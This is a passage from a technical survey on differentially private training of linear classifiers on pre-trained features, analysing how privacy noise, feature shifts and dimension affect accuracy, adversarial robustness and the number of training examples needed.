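With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 180° for two classes and about 96° for ten. *Position* (2025), an essay on simple linear models of neural networks, notes that the features then occupy only about as many dimensions as there are classes, however wide the layer. Many proofs of neural collapse treat the features as free variables and ignore the data. Wu and Mondelli (2025) take the data into account in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* and prove that, for a three-layer network, weights with a small training loss and a small gradient nearly have the first property.

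For two classes, Wang and colleagues rotate the feature space so that the ideal features are e1 = (1, 0, …, 0) for class +1 and −e1 for class −1. Only the first coordinate then carries information, and the margin is 1. Real features deviate from these points, especially when the private images differ from the public ones. The feature shift β is the largest difference in any coordinate between a feature vector and its ideal (the ℓ∞ distance). On CIFAR-10, they measured a median β of about 0.10 for a vision transformer with 768 features and about 0.20 for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

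### One noisy step

The theory mainly covers a single full-batch step from zero weights. At that point every score is zero, so the logistic loss gives each example the same factor of 1/2, and the example adds yx/2 to the weights. With ideal features, yx equals e1 for both classes, and n examples add up to (n/2)e1. Let G be the most that one example can change the gradient sum. The learning rate and the division by n rescale the weights without moving the boundary, so one can leave them out:

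w = (n/2)e1 + ξ, with ξ ~ N(0, s²I) and s = G/√(2ρ).

This s is the earlier formula for σ with T = 1 and G in place of the clipping norm.

A test point at e1 has the score n/2 + ξ1. The classifier gets it wrong only if the single Gaussian number ξ1 falls below −n/2, which happens with probability at most exp(−n²/(8s²)). With G = 1, the error rate is therefore below a target κ once

n ≥ 2√(ln(1/κ)/ρ).

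The number of examples needed does not depend on the dimension d. The other d − 1 weights are entirely noise, but an ideal test point has zeros in those coordinates, so these weights contribute nothing to its score. At ρ = 0.02, reaching an error rate of 1% takes 31 examples, and reaching one in a million takes 53.

### Features that miss the ideal

Now let each feature vector be x = y·e1 + v, where no coordinate of the shift v exceeds β in absolute value. Without noise, a test point's score is proportional to the sum of its inner products with the training examples, each multiplied by that example's label. The ideal parts, y·e1, contribute 1 to each inner product in favour of the correct class, while the shifts can contribute up to β²d against it.

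If β is at most d^(−1/2), the shifts cannot outweigh the ideal parts, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training without privacy makes no errors. Allowing for shifts in the first coordinate as well, a strictly safe limit is 1/(1 + √(d − 1)), which is 0.0099 instead of 0.01 for d = 10,000. Above the limit, shifts can mislead the classifier, but independent shifts with no preferred direction average out over many examples. For such shifts, Wang and colleagues bound the error rate without privacy by

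exp(−n / (2(β⁴d² + β²d/3)))

and the error rate of noisy gradient descent by

exp(−n²ρ / (2(1 + β²d)²)) + exp(−n / (8(β⁴d² + β²d/3))).

The first term of the second bound comes from the privacy noise, which changes a test point's score by a random amount with standard deviation s‖x‖2. Shifts increase the test point's norm to at most about √(1 + β²d). They lengthen the training points by the same factor, which raises G and hence s. The product of the two effects is 1 + β²d, which is at most 2 when β ≤ d^(−1/2), so the dimension then has almost no influence.

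Wang and colleagues also consider shifts with independent coordinates. Most of the inner product of two shifts then cancels, and β⁴d² in the bounds becomes β⁴d. Without privacy, the dimension now matters only when β exceeds d^(−1/4), but the noise term does not change because it depends only on lengths. For 768 features, the limit on β is 0.19 without privacy and 0.036 with it. The transformer's measured β of 0.10 lies between these limits.

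The paper is inconsistent about how many examples all this requires. Setting the noise term equal to κ and solving for n gives

n = (1 + β²d)√(2 ln(1/κ)/ρ).

The theorem's stated number of examples seems to be missing a square root. It contains the square of 1 + β²d, and ρ is not under a square root. The paper's summary table instead has β²d to the first power, divided by √(2ρ), which agrees with the bound. With the transformer's β, ρ = 0.02 and a 1% error rate, the bound implies about 190 examples, while the theorem's expression gives about 4,000. A companion theorem for fixed shifts has the same problem, since the value it gives for n is the one its own bound implies for n².

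The second term, by contrast, is too small. The theorem and the table both say it grows as β²d · ln(1/κ), but the bound implies 8(β⁴d² + β²d/3) ln(1/κ), which grows as (β²d)² once β²d exceeds 1. For the transformer, this corrected term comes to about 2,300 examples, so ordinary variation among the features would require more data than privacy does. If the coordinates of the shifts are independent, the term drops to 3 examples, and only privacy requires more.

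### Perturbing the training data or the test data

Random perturbations of ideal features by up to r per coordinate, chosen without knowing the final weights, also increase s‖x‖2. Perturbing the test features increases ‖x‖2. Perturbing the training features increases G and therefore s, even if the test features are clean. Either perturbation alone multiplies the number of examples needed to offset the privacy noise by about √(1 + r²d), and both together multiply it by 1 + r²d.

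A constant offset in the training features can affect private training even when it has no effect on training without privacy. Suppose every training feature moves by the same vector u, as might happen if a hospital's scanner is slightly brighter than those behind the public images. With equally many examples of each class, the offset cancels from the gradient sum, because half the examples add u and the other half subtract it. Training without privacy therefore reaches the same classifier as before. Private training needs more noise, because the noise must be scaled to the full length of each example, which is now longer. If no coordinate of u exceeds 0.1 and d = 10,000, the feature vectors can be ten times longer than before, and the noise ten times larger. The paper's table gives the harm from an offset as proportional to r√d, but its text gives r²d. The table's rate is right if the test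 features are clean, and the text's rate is right if they carry the offset too.

With unequal classes, the offset no longer cancels. If 10% of the examples belong to class −1, the gradient sum is (n/2)(e1 + 0.8u). Wang and colleagues account for the part of u that opposes e1, which can reduce the signal by 8% when r = 0.1. The other coordinates of u help an attacker much more. For n = d = 10,000 and an offset of ±0.1 in every coordinate, each uninformative weight becomes ±400, while the informative one stays near 5,000. The absolute weights sum to about 4 million, so r∞ at e1 is around 0.001 even without privacy noise.

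| Perturbation of size r | Growth in n due to privacy noise | Size at which d begins to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Random, training or test features | √(1 + r²d) | d^(−1/2) |
| Random, both | 1 + r²d | d^(−1/2) |
| Constant offset, training features, equal classes | √(1 + r²d) | d^(−1/2) |
| Adversarial, test features | proportional to rd | 1/d |

### An attacker who knows the weights

The last row is different because the attacker can match the noise. The best ℓ∞ perturbation of size r lowers the informative part of the score by r · n/2. As with weight noise in general, the noise alone gives the attacker about another 0.8ds for each unit of r. The prediction flips when the two effects add up to n/2, so

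r∞ ≈ 1 / (1 + 1.6ds/n).

A random perturbation has no such relation to the noise, so its d contributions mostly cancel and add up to about rs√d. The same is true of any perturbation v chosen before the noise ξ is drawn, because ξ·v then has standard deviation s‖v‖2. An attacker therefore gains the extra factor of √d only by learning the weights, which differential privacy makes safe to publish.

With n = d = 10,000, G = 1 and a test point at e1, the informative weight is 5,000. Without noise, the other weights are zero and r∞ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 (ε ≈ 5.3 for δ = 10⁻⁵), the noise has s = 1. The 10,000 noisy weights add about 8,000 to ‖w‖1, and r∞ falls to 5,000/13,000, or about 0.39. At ρ = 0.02 (ε ≈ 0.98), s = 5, the noise adds about 40,000, and r∞ is about 0.11. The attacker then lowers the first feature from 1 to 0.89, which produces 11% of the change in score. The other 89% comes from features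 that carry no information.

The problem does not show up in either clean accuracy or the ℓ2 flipping distance. The clean score at ρ = 0.02 lies 1,000 standard deviations from zero. The shrinkage formula for ℓ2 attacks gives r2 = 0.9998 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.995 at ρ = 0.02. The noise barely changes the ℓ2 norm because the norm adds squares, and 10,000 weights of about 5 contribute 250,000 to the sum, compared with 25 million from the informative weight.

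The next table keeps n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.02 and varies the dimension. In the row for random perturbations, the first feature moves by r against the class, and every other feature moves by r up or down at random. Here r is the size at which flipping the prediction requires a three-standard-deviation event.

| | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Random perturbation | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
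| r∞ | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.0013 |

Wang and colleagues express the difference as two thresholds: the number of examples needed does not depend on d if random perturbations stay below d^(−1/2) or adversarial ones stay below 1/d. An adversarial perturbation above 1/d does not necessarily succeed. In the example, 1/d is 0.0001, and the classifier withstands perturbations a thousand times larger because it was trained on 10,000 examples. When the noise dominates, r∞ is proportional to n/(ds), so ten times as many features require ten times as many examples to keep r∞ the same.

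G = 1 is also larger than necessary. At zero weights, an ideal feature vector has a gradient of length 1/2, so a developer could set the clipping norm to 1/2 and halve the noise. That would raise r∞ from 0.39 to 0.56 at ρ = 0.5, and from 0.11 to 0.20 at ρ = 0.02.

The choice of e1 as the ideal feature matters more. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it changes neither r2 nor the distribution of the Gaussian noise. It does change the ℓ∞ norm, and neural collapse does not make a class mean line up with a single coordinate. The earlier contrast between concentrated and evenly spread weights therefore applies here too. If the ideal features have length 1 but are spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, r∞ is 0.01 both without noise and with s = 5.

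The fall from d^(−1/2) to 1/d is specific to the case of one informative coordinate. Even in that case, the noisy classifier's r∞ is 0.11, eleven times that of the spread classifier. A change of 0.11 in each of 10,000 coordinates is also large relative to the feature vector it alters, with an ℓ2 length of 11 compared with 1. The bounds for random shifts are less affected by rotation, because they require only an upper limit on the ℓ2 length of v, for which the paper uses β√d.

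### Principal components and centring

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is the projection by principal component analysis (PCA) described earlier. For two classes, one direction is enough, so the projection reduces each example to one number and noisy gradient descent adds noise to only one weight. Let the estimated direction be e1 + Δ, where no coordinate of the error Δ exceeds β0.

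The paper gives ββ0d < 1 as the condition for a dimension-free error rate, which is weaker than β²d ≤ 1 whenever the estimated direction is more accurate than a typical feature vector. A direct calculation gives nearly the same condition, since the projected example, y(1 + Δ1) + v1 + Δ·v, has the correct sign as long as β + β0 + ββ0d < 1. For the transformer, with β = 0.10 and 768 features, β0 has to be below about 0.012. The theorem's formula is much stricter because it contains terms in β0d without the factor β, and it requires β0 < 0.0005 for the transformer. The direct calculation has no such terms, so they probably come from the proof and not from a weakness of the method.

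In the theory, the direction comes from m public examples, and with PCA its error β0 shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Wang and colleagues also suggest using the mean of the public features in one class, which gives an error proportional to β/√m. Both rates assume that the public and private classes differ in the same direction. If they do not, more public data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. PCA also assumes that the features vary more between the classes than in any other direction. The paper's version of PCA does not first subtract the mean, so a constant offset longer than 1 breaks this assumption, and the leading component would point along the offset. In their experiment, Wang and colleagues ran PCA on the private features for simplicity, and the stated privacy budget does not cover this step.

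The theorem on PCA covers random shifts. Against an attacker who can change the original features, the projected classifier has weights proportional to e1 + Δ, so errors in the estimated direction replace privacy noise. In the example with d = 10,000 and ρ = 0.02, the noise in each uninformative weight is 0.001 times the informative weight. If the coordinates of Δ also have a standard deviation of 0.001, r∞ stays at 0.11 after projection. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raises r∞ to 0.56. Projection therefore helps against ℓ∞ attacks only if the public data determine the direction more precisely than private training would have.

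Feature normalization, the second remedy, subtracts the average feature vector from every example to remove constant offsets. When the classes are the same size, the average is exactly u, so the features return to e1 and −e1. If 90% of the examples belong to class +1, centring gives 0.2e1 for that class and −1.8e1 for the other. Both vectors still point in the correct direction, and dividing each by its length restores e1 and −e1. With real features, however, that division also magnifies the shifts in the larger class fivefold.

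Centring also affects privacy, because the average depends on every example in the data. Wang and colleagues calculate that removing one example changes the gradient sum by n/(n − 1), which is at most 2 and does not depend on d. Their calculation assumes that the data consist of two ideal points plus an offset, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including one with an extreme outlier that shifts the average used to centre all the other examples. A developer can instead take the average from public data, or publish a noisy average of the private features and clip the centred features afterwards.

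The noisy average is practical in the earlier example, where the offset is 0.1 per coordinate and the feature vectors have a length of about 10. Using an additional ρ of 0.02 to compute it leaves an error of about 0.005 per coordinate for n = 10,000. The remaining offset has a length of 0.5 instead of 10, so the noise in training is close to what it would be without an offset. r∞ therefore returns to roughly 0.11, the value for ideal features, since centring does not reduce the noise that remains.

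### How far the assumptions hold

A single step works well for ideal features because the first gradient already points in the right direction. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to several steps and find that the dependence on dimension remains. Further steps can reduce the ℓ∞ flipping distance, because the gradients shrink during training but the noise does not. If the average gradient over a longer run is a tenth of the first one, r∞ in the example at ρ = 0.02 falls from 0.11 to 0.012.

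One step may be too few when the features are imperfect. In the example with a 90–10 class split and an offset of ±0.1 in 10,000 coordinates, a classifier trained with one step and no noise assigns every shifted example of the smaller class to the larger one. An intercept and more steps could correct this, but would require more noise.

The transformer's features are too far from ideal for the theorem to guarantee that accuracy is independent of dimension, since their β of 0.10 is almost three times the limit of 0.036. The limit may be stricter than necessary, because β measures only the largest shift in any coordinate, while the effect of the noise depends on the ℓ2 length of the whole shift. That length is 2.8 if all 768 coordinates are off by 0.10, but 0.10 if only one is. Measuring the length would therefore test the theory better than measuring β.

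The features also have to suit the private task. Su and colleagues confirm earlier findings that neural collapse on the training images does not carry over to test images, and private images from another source may fit the pattern even less well. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* analyses a network pre-trained on one dataset and privately fine-tuned on a rotated version of it. The bound on the network's loss rises with the angle of rotation, and pre-training can become worse than starting from scratch. In the paper's experiments at ε = 3, rotating CIFAR-10 images by 22.5° reduced the accuracy of a privately fine-tuned ResNet from 91% to 66%, and rotating them by 67.5° reduced it to 37%. These figures cover only private fine-tuning, so some of the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to privacy.

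The most restrictive assumption is that the attacker changes features directly. Someone who uploads an image controls its pixels, and the frozen network can turn a tiny change in them into a large change in features. Su and colleagues tested this on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 without privacy. Adversarial perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero and moved an image's features from near its own class mean to near another. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly changed the features.

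In the two-class model, such a change moves a feature vector from e1 to near −e1. Its first coordinate shifts by about 2, which exceeds even the noise-free classifier's r∞ of 1. If pixel attacks can do this, privacy noise in the last layer makes little practical difference, because the attacks would succeed without the noise.

The noise starts to matter when the frozen network resists pixel attacks. Su and colleagues found that adversarial training produces networks in which clean and perturbed training images collapse to the same class means, although the perturbed images scatter more widely. This scatter is the kind of feature shift the theory describes, and an attacker who knows the noisy last layer could try to align it with the noise. How much this strengthens the attack depends on which directions in feature space the attacker can reach by changing pixels, which the ℓ∞ bound on features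 does not capture.

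## How many training examples privacy and robustness require together

So far, every loss of flipping distance has come from noisy gradient descent, and a different private algorithm might avoid it. For example, a developer could add the noise somewhere else or pick the classifier at random from a long list of candidates. Analyzing one algorithm only gives a number of training examples that is enough for that algorithm. A lower bound on sample complexity applies to all private algorithms, giving a number of examples below which none of them can reach a stated robust accuracy on every dataset of a given kind.

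Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces*, prove lower bounds on the number of examples needed for learning that is both private and robust to ℓ2 perturbations, and give algorithms that nearly match most of these bounds. They find that in high dimensions, a learner generally needs more examples to be both private and robust than to be either alone.

### The learning problem

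All inputs lie in the unit ball (‖x‖2 ≤ 1), and the intercept is zero. Some unit vector w*, unknown to the learner, classifies every possible input correctly with margin γ (y(w*·x) ≥ γ). The learner receives n random examples and must, with high probability, output a classifier whose robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.9γ is at least 1 − α, for some small α.

The learner may therefore give up a tenth of the margin. Some allowance is necessary because, as Ghazi and colleagues point out, keeping the full margin is as hard for a proper learner as learning with no margin, which is impossible under differential privacy with any finite number of examples.

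A proper learner outputs a linear classifier, while an improper learner may output any rule that assigns labels to inputs, such as a majority vote among several linear classifiers. Noisy gradient descent on a linear model is a proper learner. Because improper learners are less restricted, a lower bound that also covers them is stronger.

The bounds also depend on δ. Pure differential privacy requires δ = 0, which excludes Gaussian noise because its privacy loss has no upper limit. Approximate differential privacy allows a positive δ, which here is well below 1/n.

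The table gives the order of n for ε around 1 and d ≥ 1/γ², without constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Order of n | γ = 0.05, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust only | 1/γ² | 400 |
| Private only | 1/γ² | 400 |
| Both, approximate privacy, proper | √d/γ | 2,000 |
| Both, approximate privacy, improper | between 1/γ² and √d/γ | 400 to 2,000 |
| Both, pure privacy | d | 10,000 |

The orders 1/γ², √d/γ and d are equal when d = 1/γ², which is 400 features in the example, and the gaps between them widen as d grows. With a million features, they are 400, 20,000 and 1,000,000.

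*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, without privacy, robustness raises the worst-case number of training examples by at most a constant factor, whatever perturbations the attacker may use.

### Why privacy alone is cheaper

Nguyễn, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2019), in *Efficient Private Algorithms for Learning Large-Margin Halfspaces*, showed that a private learner with no robustness requirement needs only about 1/(αεγ²) examples, regardless of the number of features. Their algorithm multiplies each input by a random matrix A with m rows, d columns and entries ±1/√m, where m is about 1/γ² times a logarithm. This nearly preserves lengths and angles, and therefore most of the margin. The algorithm then trains a private classifier u on the m resulting numbers, so the privacy noise enters m weights instead of d, and publishes w = Aᵀu, a weight vector for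 the original inputs.

The resulting classifier is accurate but easy to fool, for a reason that has little to do with the noise. Its score w·x equals u·(Ax), the score in the small space, but its weight vector has a larger norm. When d is much larger than m, Aᵀ stretches vectors by a factor of about √(d/m), which shrinks the distance needed to flip a prediction by the same factor. With m = 400 and d = 10,000, the factor is 5, so a flipping distance of 0.05 in the small space becomes 0.01 in the original one. Raising m towards d would prevent this, but training would again add noise to about d weights.

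Even without robustness, private learning can't use many fewer examples than this. Ghazi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 1/(εγ²) that also covers improper learners and approximate privacy. Their hard dataset has d = 1/γ² features, and each input has one nonzero feature, equal to +1 or −1. A hidden sign for each feature determines whether its value agrees with the label. Learning one sign privately takes about 1/ε examples, and there are 1/γ² signs to learn. Nguyễn and colleagues had proved a bound of the same order for pure privacy and proper learners.

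### Pure privacy: a packing argument

The proof of the d/ε bound uses a large collection of learning tasks, no two of which share a solution. Each task corresponds to one of K nearly orthogonal unit vectors w1, …, wK, where K can be exponential in the dimension d. Task i has only two possible inputs, 1.01γ·wi with the label +1 and −1.01γ·wi with the label −1, and wi classifies both correctly with a margin of 1.01γ.

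To solve task i robustly, a classifier must answer +1 everywhere within 0.9γ of the task's positive input and −1 everywhere within 0.9γ of its negative input. The negative input of another task j lies about 1.43γ from the positive input of task i, because wi and wj are nearly at right angles. This distance is less than 1.8γ, so the balls of radius 0.9γ around these two inputs overlap. At the midpoint between them, task i requires the answer +1 and task j requires −1. No classifier, linear or not, can give both answers, so a classifier can robustly solve at most one of the K tasks.

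Suppose that a learner with n examples from task i outputs a solution to it with probability 0.9. Remove the examples one by one until none are left. Under pure privacy, each removal divides that probability by at most e^ε, so the learner must output a solution to task i with probability at least 0.9e^(−εn) even when it has no data. The same holds for every other task, and the empty dataset is the same for all of them. Since no output solves two tasks, the K probabilities add up to at most 1:

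K · 0.9e^(−εn) ≤ 1, and so n ≥ ln(0.9K)/ε.

Because ln K grows in proportion to d, n must be at least of order d/ε.

Robustness is essential to this argument. Without it, the balls shrink to points, and a single rule can label all 2K of them correctly.

The proof requires inner products below 0.01 between the vectors, which keeps the algebra short but makes the constant very small. The balls still overlap at inner products of up to 0.58. Choosing vectors at random under this looser limit gives K of about e^860 for d = 10,000, so the minimum is roughly 860/ε examples. This is well below the 10,000 in the table, which ignores constants, but it applies to every learner with pure privacy.

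To prove the matching upper bound, Ghazi and colleagues use the exponential mechanism, a standard private method that picks an output at random and favours those with good scores. They use it to pick a unit vector w with probability proportional to e^(−εk/2), where k is the number of training examples that w fails to classify with margin 0.95γ. The probability that a random unit vector points almost exactly along w* is exponentially small in d, and about d/ε examples are enough for the scores to offset this small probability.

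### Approximate privacy: a fingerprinting argument

The packing argument fails when δ is positive. Each removal may then also subtract δ from the probability, so the probability can be zero after about ln(1/δ)/ε removals, or about 12 when ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The bound for approximate privacy instead uses fingerprinting, the idea that an output revealing too much about an average also reveals who contributed to it.

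In one example, every input coordinate is ±1/√d. Each coordinate of a hidden mean vector z is uniformly random between −1/√d and 1/√d, and the inputs are then drawn at random with mean z. The training set contains each input x with the label +1 and its mirror image −x with the label −1. The direction of z is then a good classifier, with a typical flipping distance of about 0.58.

Ghazi and colleagues take the central step from a 2017 theorem by Steinke and Ullman, but a short calculation gives the idea. For a learner that outputs a vector w, integrating by parts over each coordinate of z gives the identity

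sum over all n examples of E[w·(x − z)] = 2E[w·z],

where x stands for the training input multiplied by its label. The left side measures how much better w fits its own training examples than their mean. The right side measures how well w matches the hidden mean. A learner can't have a large right side without fitting its training examples noticeably better than new ones.

Privacy limits that extra fit. For a new example and a unit vector w, the quantity w·(x − z) averages zero and has a standard deviation of at most 1/√d. For small ε, privacy allows its average on a training example to rise to only about ε/√d, apart from a small term in δ. All n examples together contribute at most nε/√d, so

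n ≥ 2√d · E[w·z]/ε, approximately.

The required size of w·z depends on whether the classifier must be robust. The score of a new example is w·z plus or minus about 1/√d. For clean accuracy, w·z = 3/√d is plenty, and the inequality requires at least 6/ε examples, whatever the dimension. To withstand perturbations of size 0.5, w·z has to be around 0.5, which requires at least √d/ε examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, the minimum is 12 examples for clean accuracy and 200 for robustness.

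This applies to large margins. In the formal proof, Ghazi and colleagues discard the rare inputs that lie too close to the boundary, so the margin holds for every remaining input. They conclude that a robust proper learner needs on the order of √d examples.

The construction for smaller margins combines many copies of the hard problem. Let γ0 be the large margin and set T = γ0/γ. Split the d coordinates into T² blocks, each with its own hidden mean, and let every input be nonzero in only one randomly chosen block. A unit vector w* that solves the problem in every block must divide its length among them, leaving a part of length 1/T in each, so the margin drops from γ0 to γ0/T = γ.

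A learner that succeeds on the combined problem must succeed on most of the blocks. Each block has d/T² coordinates and so needs about √(d/T²) = √d/T examples. The T² blocks together need about T√d examples, which is of order √d/γ. If γ0 = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, 10,000 coordinates form 100 blocks of 100, and each block needs about 10 examples, for a total of about 1,000. The formal proof uses much more conservative constants and covers only margins of at most 0.01, so the 2,000 in the table illustrates the scaling and is not a proven minimum.

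The same scale appears in the earlier formula for noisy gradient descent. The noise becomes as long as the noise-free weight vector when n = √d/(a√(2ρ)), where a measures how well the gradients agree. With inputs in the unit ball and margin γ, each vector yx has a component of at least γ along w*, so the average of these vectors has length at least γ. Setting a = γ gives √d/(γ√(2ρ)), or 2,000 examples at ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 at ρ = 0.02. In the block construction, a is about as small as the margin permits, and no private proper learner can avoid the dependence on √d/γ. Noisy gradient descent can need far fewer examples when the gradients agree better.

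### A private perceptron that nearly matches the bound

A general method for private convex optimization already works with about √d/γ examples, but it takes time of order n²d. Ghazi and colleagues give a faster algorithm, the DP Batch Perceptron, and measure its robust accuracy on digit images. It adapts the perceptron, a classic algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. The algorithm starts from w = 0, and each round runs as follows.

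1. Form a batch by including each training example with probability p.
2. Collect the mistakes, which are the examples that w classifies wrongly or with a flipping distance below 0.95γ.
3. Count the mistakes and add random noise to the count. If the result is low enough, stop and output w/‖w‖2.
4. Otherwise, add yx to w for every mistake, and then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate.

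No clipping is necessary because every input has length at most 1.

To see why the algorithm stops, leave out the noise and suppose that each batch contains m mistakes. The analysis follows two quantities, the alignment w·w* and the norm ‖w‖2. Every mistake adds at least γ to the alignment, so each round adds at least γm. The norm grows more slowly, because w had a margin below 0.95γ on each of these examples. It rises by at most

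0.95γm + m²/(2‖w‖2)

per round. Once the norm exceeds 50m/γ, the second term is at most 0.01γm, and the total increase is at most 0.96γm. But w* has length 1, so the alignment can never exceed the norm. After i rounds this requires

γmi ≤ 50m/γ + 0.96γmi,

which fails when i exceeds 1,250/γ². The algorithm must have stopped by then, and it stops only when few mistakes remain.

The noise vector g from one round changes the alignment by w*·g, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ regardless of the number of features. This change is small compared with the gain of γm only if m is well above σ/γ.

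The main effect of the noise on the norm is an increase of about ‖g‖2²/(2‖w‖2). This is never negative, so it doesn't cancel over many rounds. Since ‖g‖2² is close to dσ² and the norm is at least 50m/γ, the increase is at most about γdσ²/(100m). This has to be small compared with γm. The margin γ cancels, so m must grow in proportion to σ√d. Otherwise the norm can grow as fast as the alignment, and the argument that the algorithm must stop no longer works.

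With σ = 1, γ = 0.05 and d = 10,000, a batch needs about 20 mistakes to meet the alignment requirement and about 100 to meet the norm requirement, ignoring constants. The two requirements are equal at d = 1/γ², which is also where the orders in the table begin to differ.

The batch size then determines n. Because the number of rounds T is proportional to 1/γ², the algorithm can set p = 1/√T, which is proportional to γ, and keep σ at about 1/ε times a logarithm. At constant ε, dividing the batch size by p gives

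n of order (√d + 1/γ)/γ = √d/γ + 1/γ²,

or 2,000 + 400 in the example. Ghazi and colleagues note that adapting an older analysis of a private perceptron would give √d/γ² instead, which is 40,000. Their running time is of order nd/γ. At n = 2,000, that is about a hundred times less than n²d.

These comparisons concern growth rates, and the constants in the proof are too large for a developer to use the theorem to decide how many examples to collect. One term in the theorem's formula for n is 10¹⁰/(α²γ²), which is 4 × 10¹⁴ for γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1.

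### The remaining gap and later work

Ghazi and colleagues leave open the case of improper learners under approximate privacy. Their fingerprinting argument relies on comparing the output vector w with the hidden mean, and an arbitrary rule has no such vector. The best known lower bound for these learners is the 1/γ² for private learning alone, so a private vote among linear classifiers, or some other rule, might be robust with few additional examples. No later paper appears to have settled this case.

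Results for private learning without a margin have a similar gap. They assume that each coordinate takes one of L values on a grid. According to *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (2026), the known lower bound is of order d·log*L for proper learners but only d + log*L in general, where log*L is the number of times one must take the logarithm of L to reach 1. It is at most 5 for any practical grid. *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025) gives a learner that needs about d^5.5 · log*L examples. Such learners can help when margins are extremely small, because log*L hardly grows as the grid becomes finer, but they guarantee only ordinary accuracy.

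The upper bound for approximate privacy contains a factor of 1/ε, but the lower bound of √d/γ does not, because it relies on a theorem by Steinke and Ullman that covers only ε = 1. The calculation with the hidden mean gives √d/ε for large margins, which suggests that the lower bound should contain this factor too.

Ghazi and colleagues also name ℓ∞ perturbations as an important extension. For the ideal features discussed earlier, where a single coordinate carries the label, noisy gradient descent needs n to grow in proportion to d to keep r∞ the same. This requirement is specific to the algorithm. If we know that only one feature matters, we can use the exponential mechanism to choose which one, scoring each feature by its total agreement with the labels. The chance of a wrong choice is at most d·e^(−εn/2), so with d = 10,000 and ε = 1, 28 examples reduce it below 1%. The resulting classifier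 has r∞ = 1, while noisy gradient descent with 10,000 examples reached only 0.11 at about the same ε. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to learners that must handle every possible direction of w*.

A weaker kind of privacy can also remove the dependence on d. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers inputs with coordinates ±1 and an attacker who can flip a fixed share of them. Its guarantee hides any single attribute of a person, such as one diagnosis, instead of the whole record. Changing one attribute flips only one coordinate, while the margin, measured in flips, is proportional to d, so the learner needs much less randomness and its error bound does not depend on d. But the guarantee offers no extra protection against someone trying to find out whether a person was in the data, which may be the sensitive fact in a hospital's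 records.

Real data may have no margin. In *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) examined two classes of CIFAR-10 using features from pre-trained networks. The margin was zero, but removing about 0.1% of the points made the rest linearly separable. Their private algorithm does not need the margin or the list of outliers as input. If removing s outliers leaves a margin of γ, the algorithm's error is of order 1/(εγ²n) + s/(γn), up to logarithms. With 0.1% outliers and a margin of 0.05, the second term is 2%. However, like the algorithm of Nguyễn and colleagues, it trains on randomly projected inputs and maps the weights back, so it can shorten the flipping distance in the same way.

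The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on how the inputs are distributed. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) studies inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, which vary equally in all directions and have no margin. One of the paper's private proper learners needs about d/α² + d/(αε) examples to reach an error of α plus a constant multiple of the best achievable error. The second term, which comes from privacy, is no larger than the first when ε is at least α. The paper measures only ordinary error, but for such inputs a low error also implies robustness. If the labels come from a linear classifier through the origin, another such classifier that disagrees with it on 1% of inputs differs from it in direction by only 1.8°, which is too small an angle to shorten flipping distances much. Learning takes more examples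 here, since the number needed grows with d even without privacy, but a classifier cannot be wrong in any direction without losing accuracy.

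## Convergence of private gradient descent with adversarial training

A private learner can also aim for robustness directly. Adversarial training finds the worst perturbation of each example, up to size c, and trains on the perturbed example. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) studies adversarial training of a linear classifier with noisy gradient descent.

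Deep networks need an iterative search for the worst perturbation, but a linear classifier has a formula. With a zero intercept, an ℓ2 perturbation of length c can lower the correct class's score, y w·x, by at most c‖w‖2. The logistic loss under the worst perturbation is therefore

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖2)).

Any example the attacker can flip has an adversarial loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average adversarial loss over the training set is 0.069, the attacker can flip at most 10% of the examples.

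The gradient of this loss is s(−yx + c·w/‖w‖2), where s again lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the perturbed example is badly misclassified. In a descent step, the first term adds a multiple of yx to the weights, as in ordinary training, and the second shrinks all the weights. The privacy accounting does not change, because each perturbation depends only on the current weights and one example. But for inputs in the unit ball, the gradient's length can now reach 1 + c instead of 1, so training needs slightly more noise or tighter clipping.

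The increase is much larger for ℓ∞ attacks because the loss then contains c‖w‖1, whose gradient has length c√d. With c = 0.1 and d = 10,000, one example's gradient can have length 11, and the noise must grow with it. Hayes and colleagues derive a factor of √d for this case but leave this factor out of their formula for the noise.

### Four convergence bounds

Hayes and colleagues assume inputs in the unit ball, a margin γ and full-batch training from zero weights. Let ν = σ/n be the noise per coordinate in the averaged gradient, which they call σ. All four of their bounds on the expected training loss after T steps have the form

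A · [(R² + G² + dν²)/(2ηT) + ln(1 + 1/T)] + ηdν².

| Training | A | R | G | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 − η/4 | ln T/γ | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, private | 2 − η/4 | ln T/γ | 1 | σ/n |
| Adversarial | 2 − η(1 + c)²/4 − 2c/γ | ln T/(γ − c) | 1 + c | 0 |
| Adversarial, private | 2 − η(1 + c)²/4 − 2c/γ | ln T/(γ − c) | 1 + c | σ/n |

These formulas follow the proofs. The paper's own table has c/(Tγ) in one place where the proof gives c/(Tηγ).

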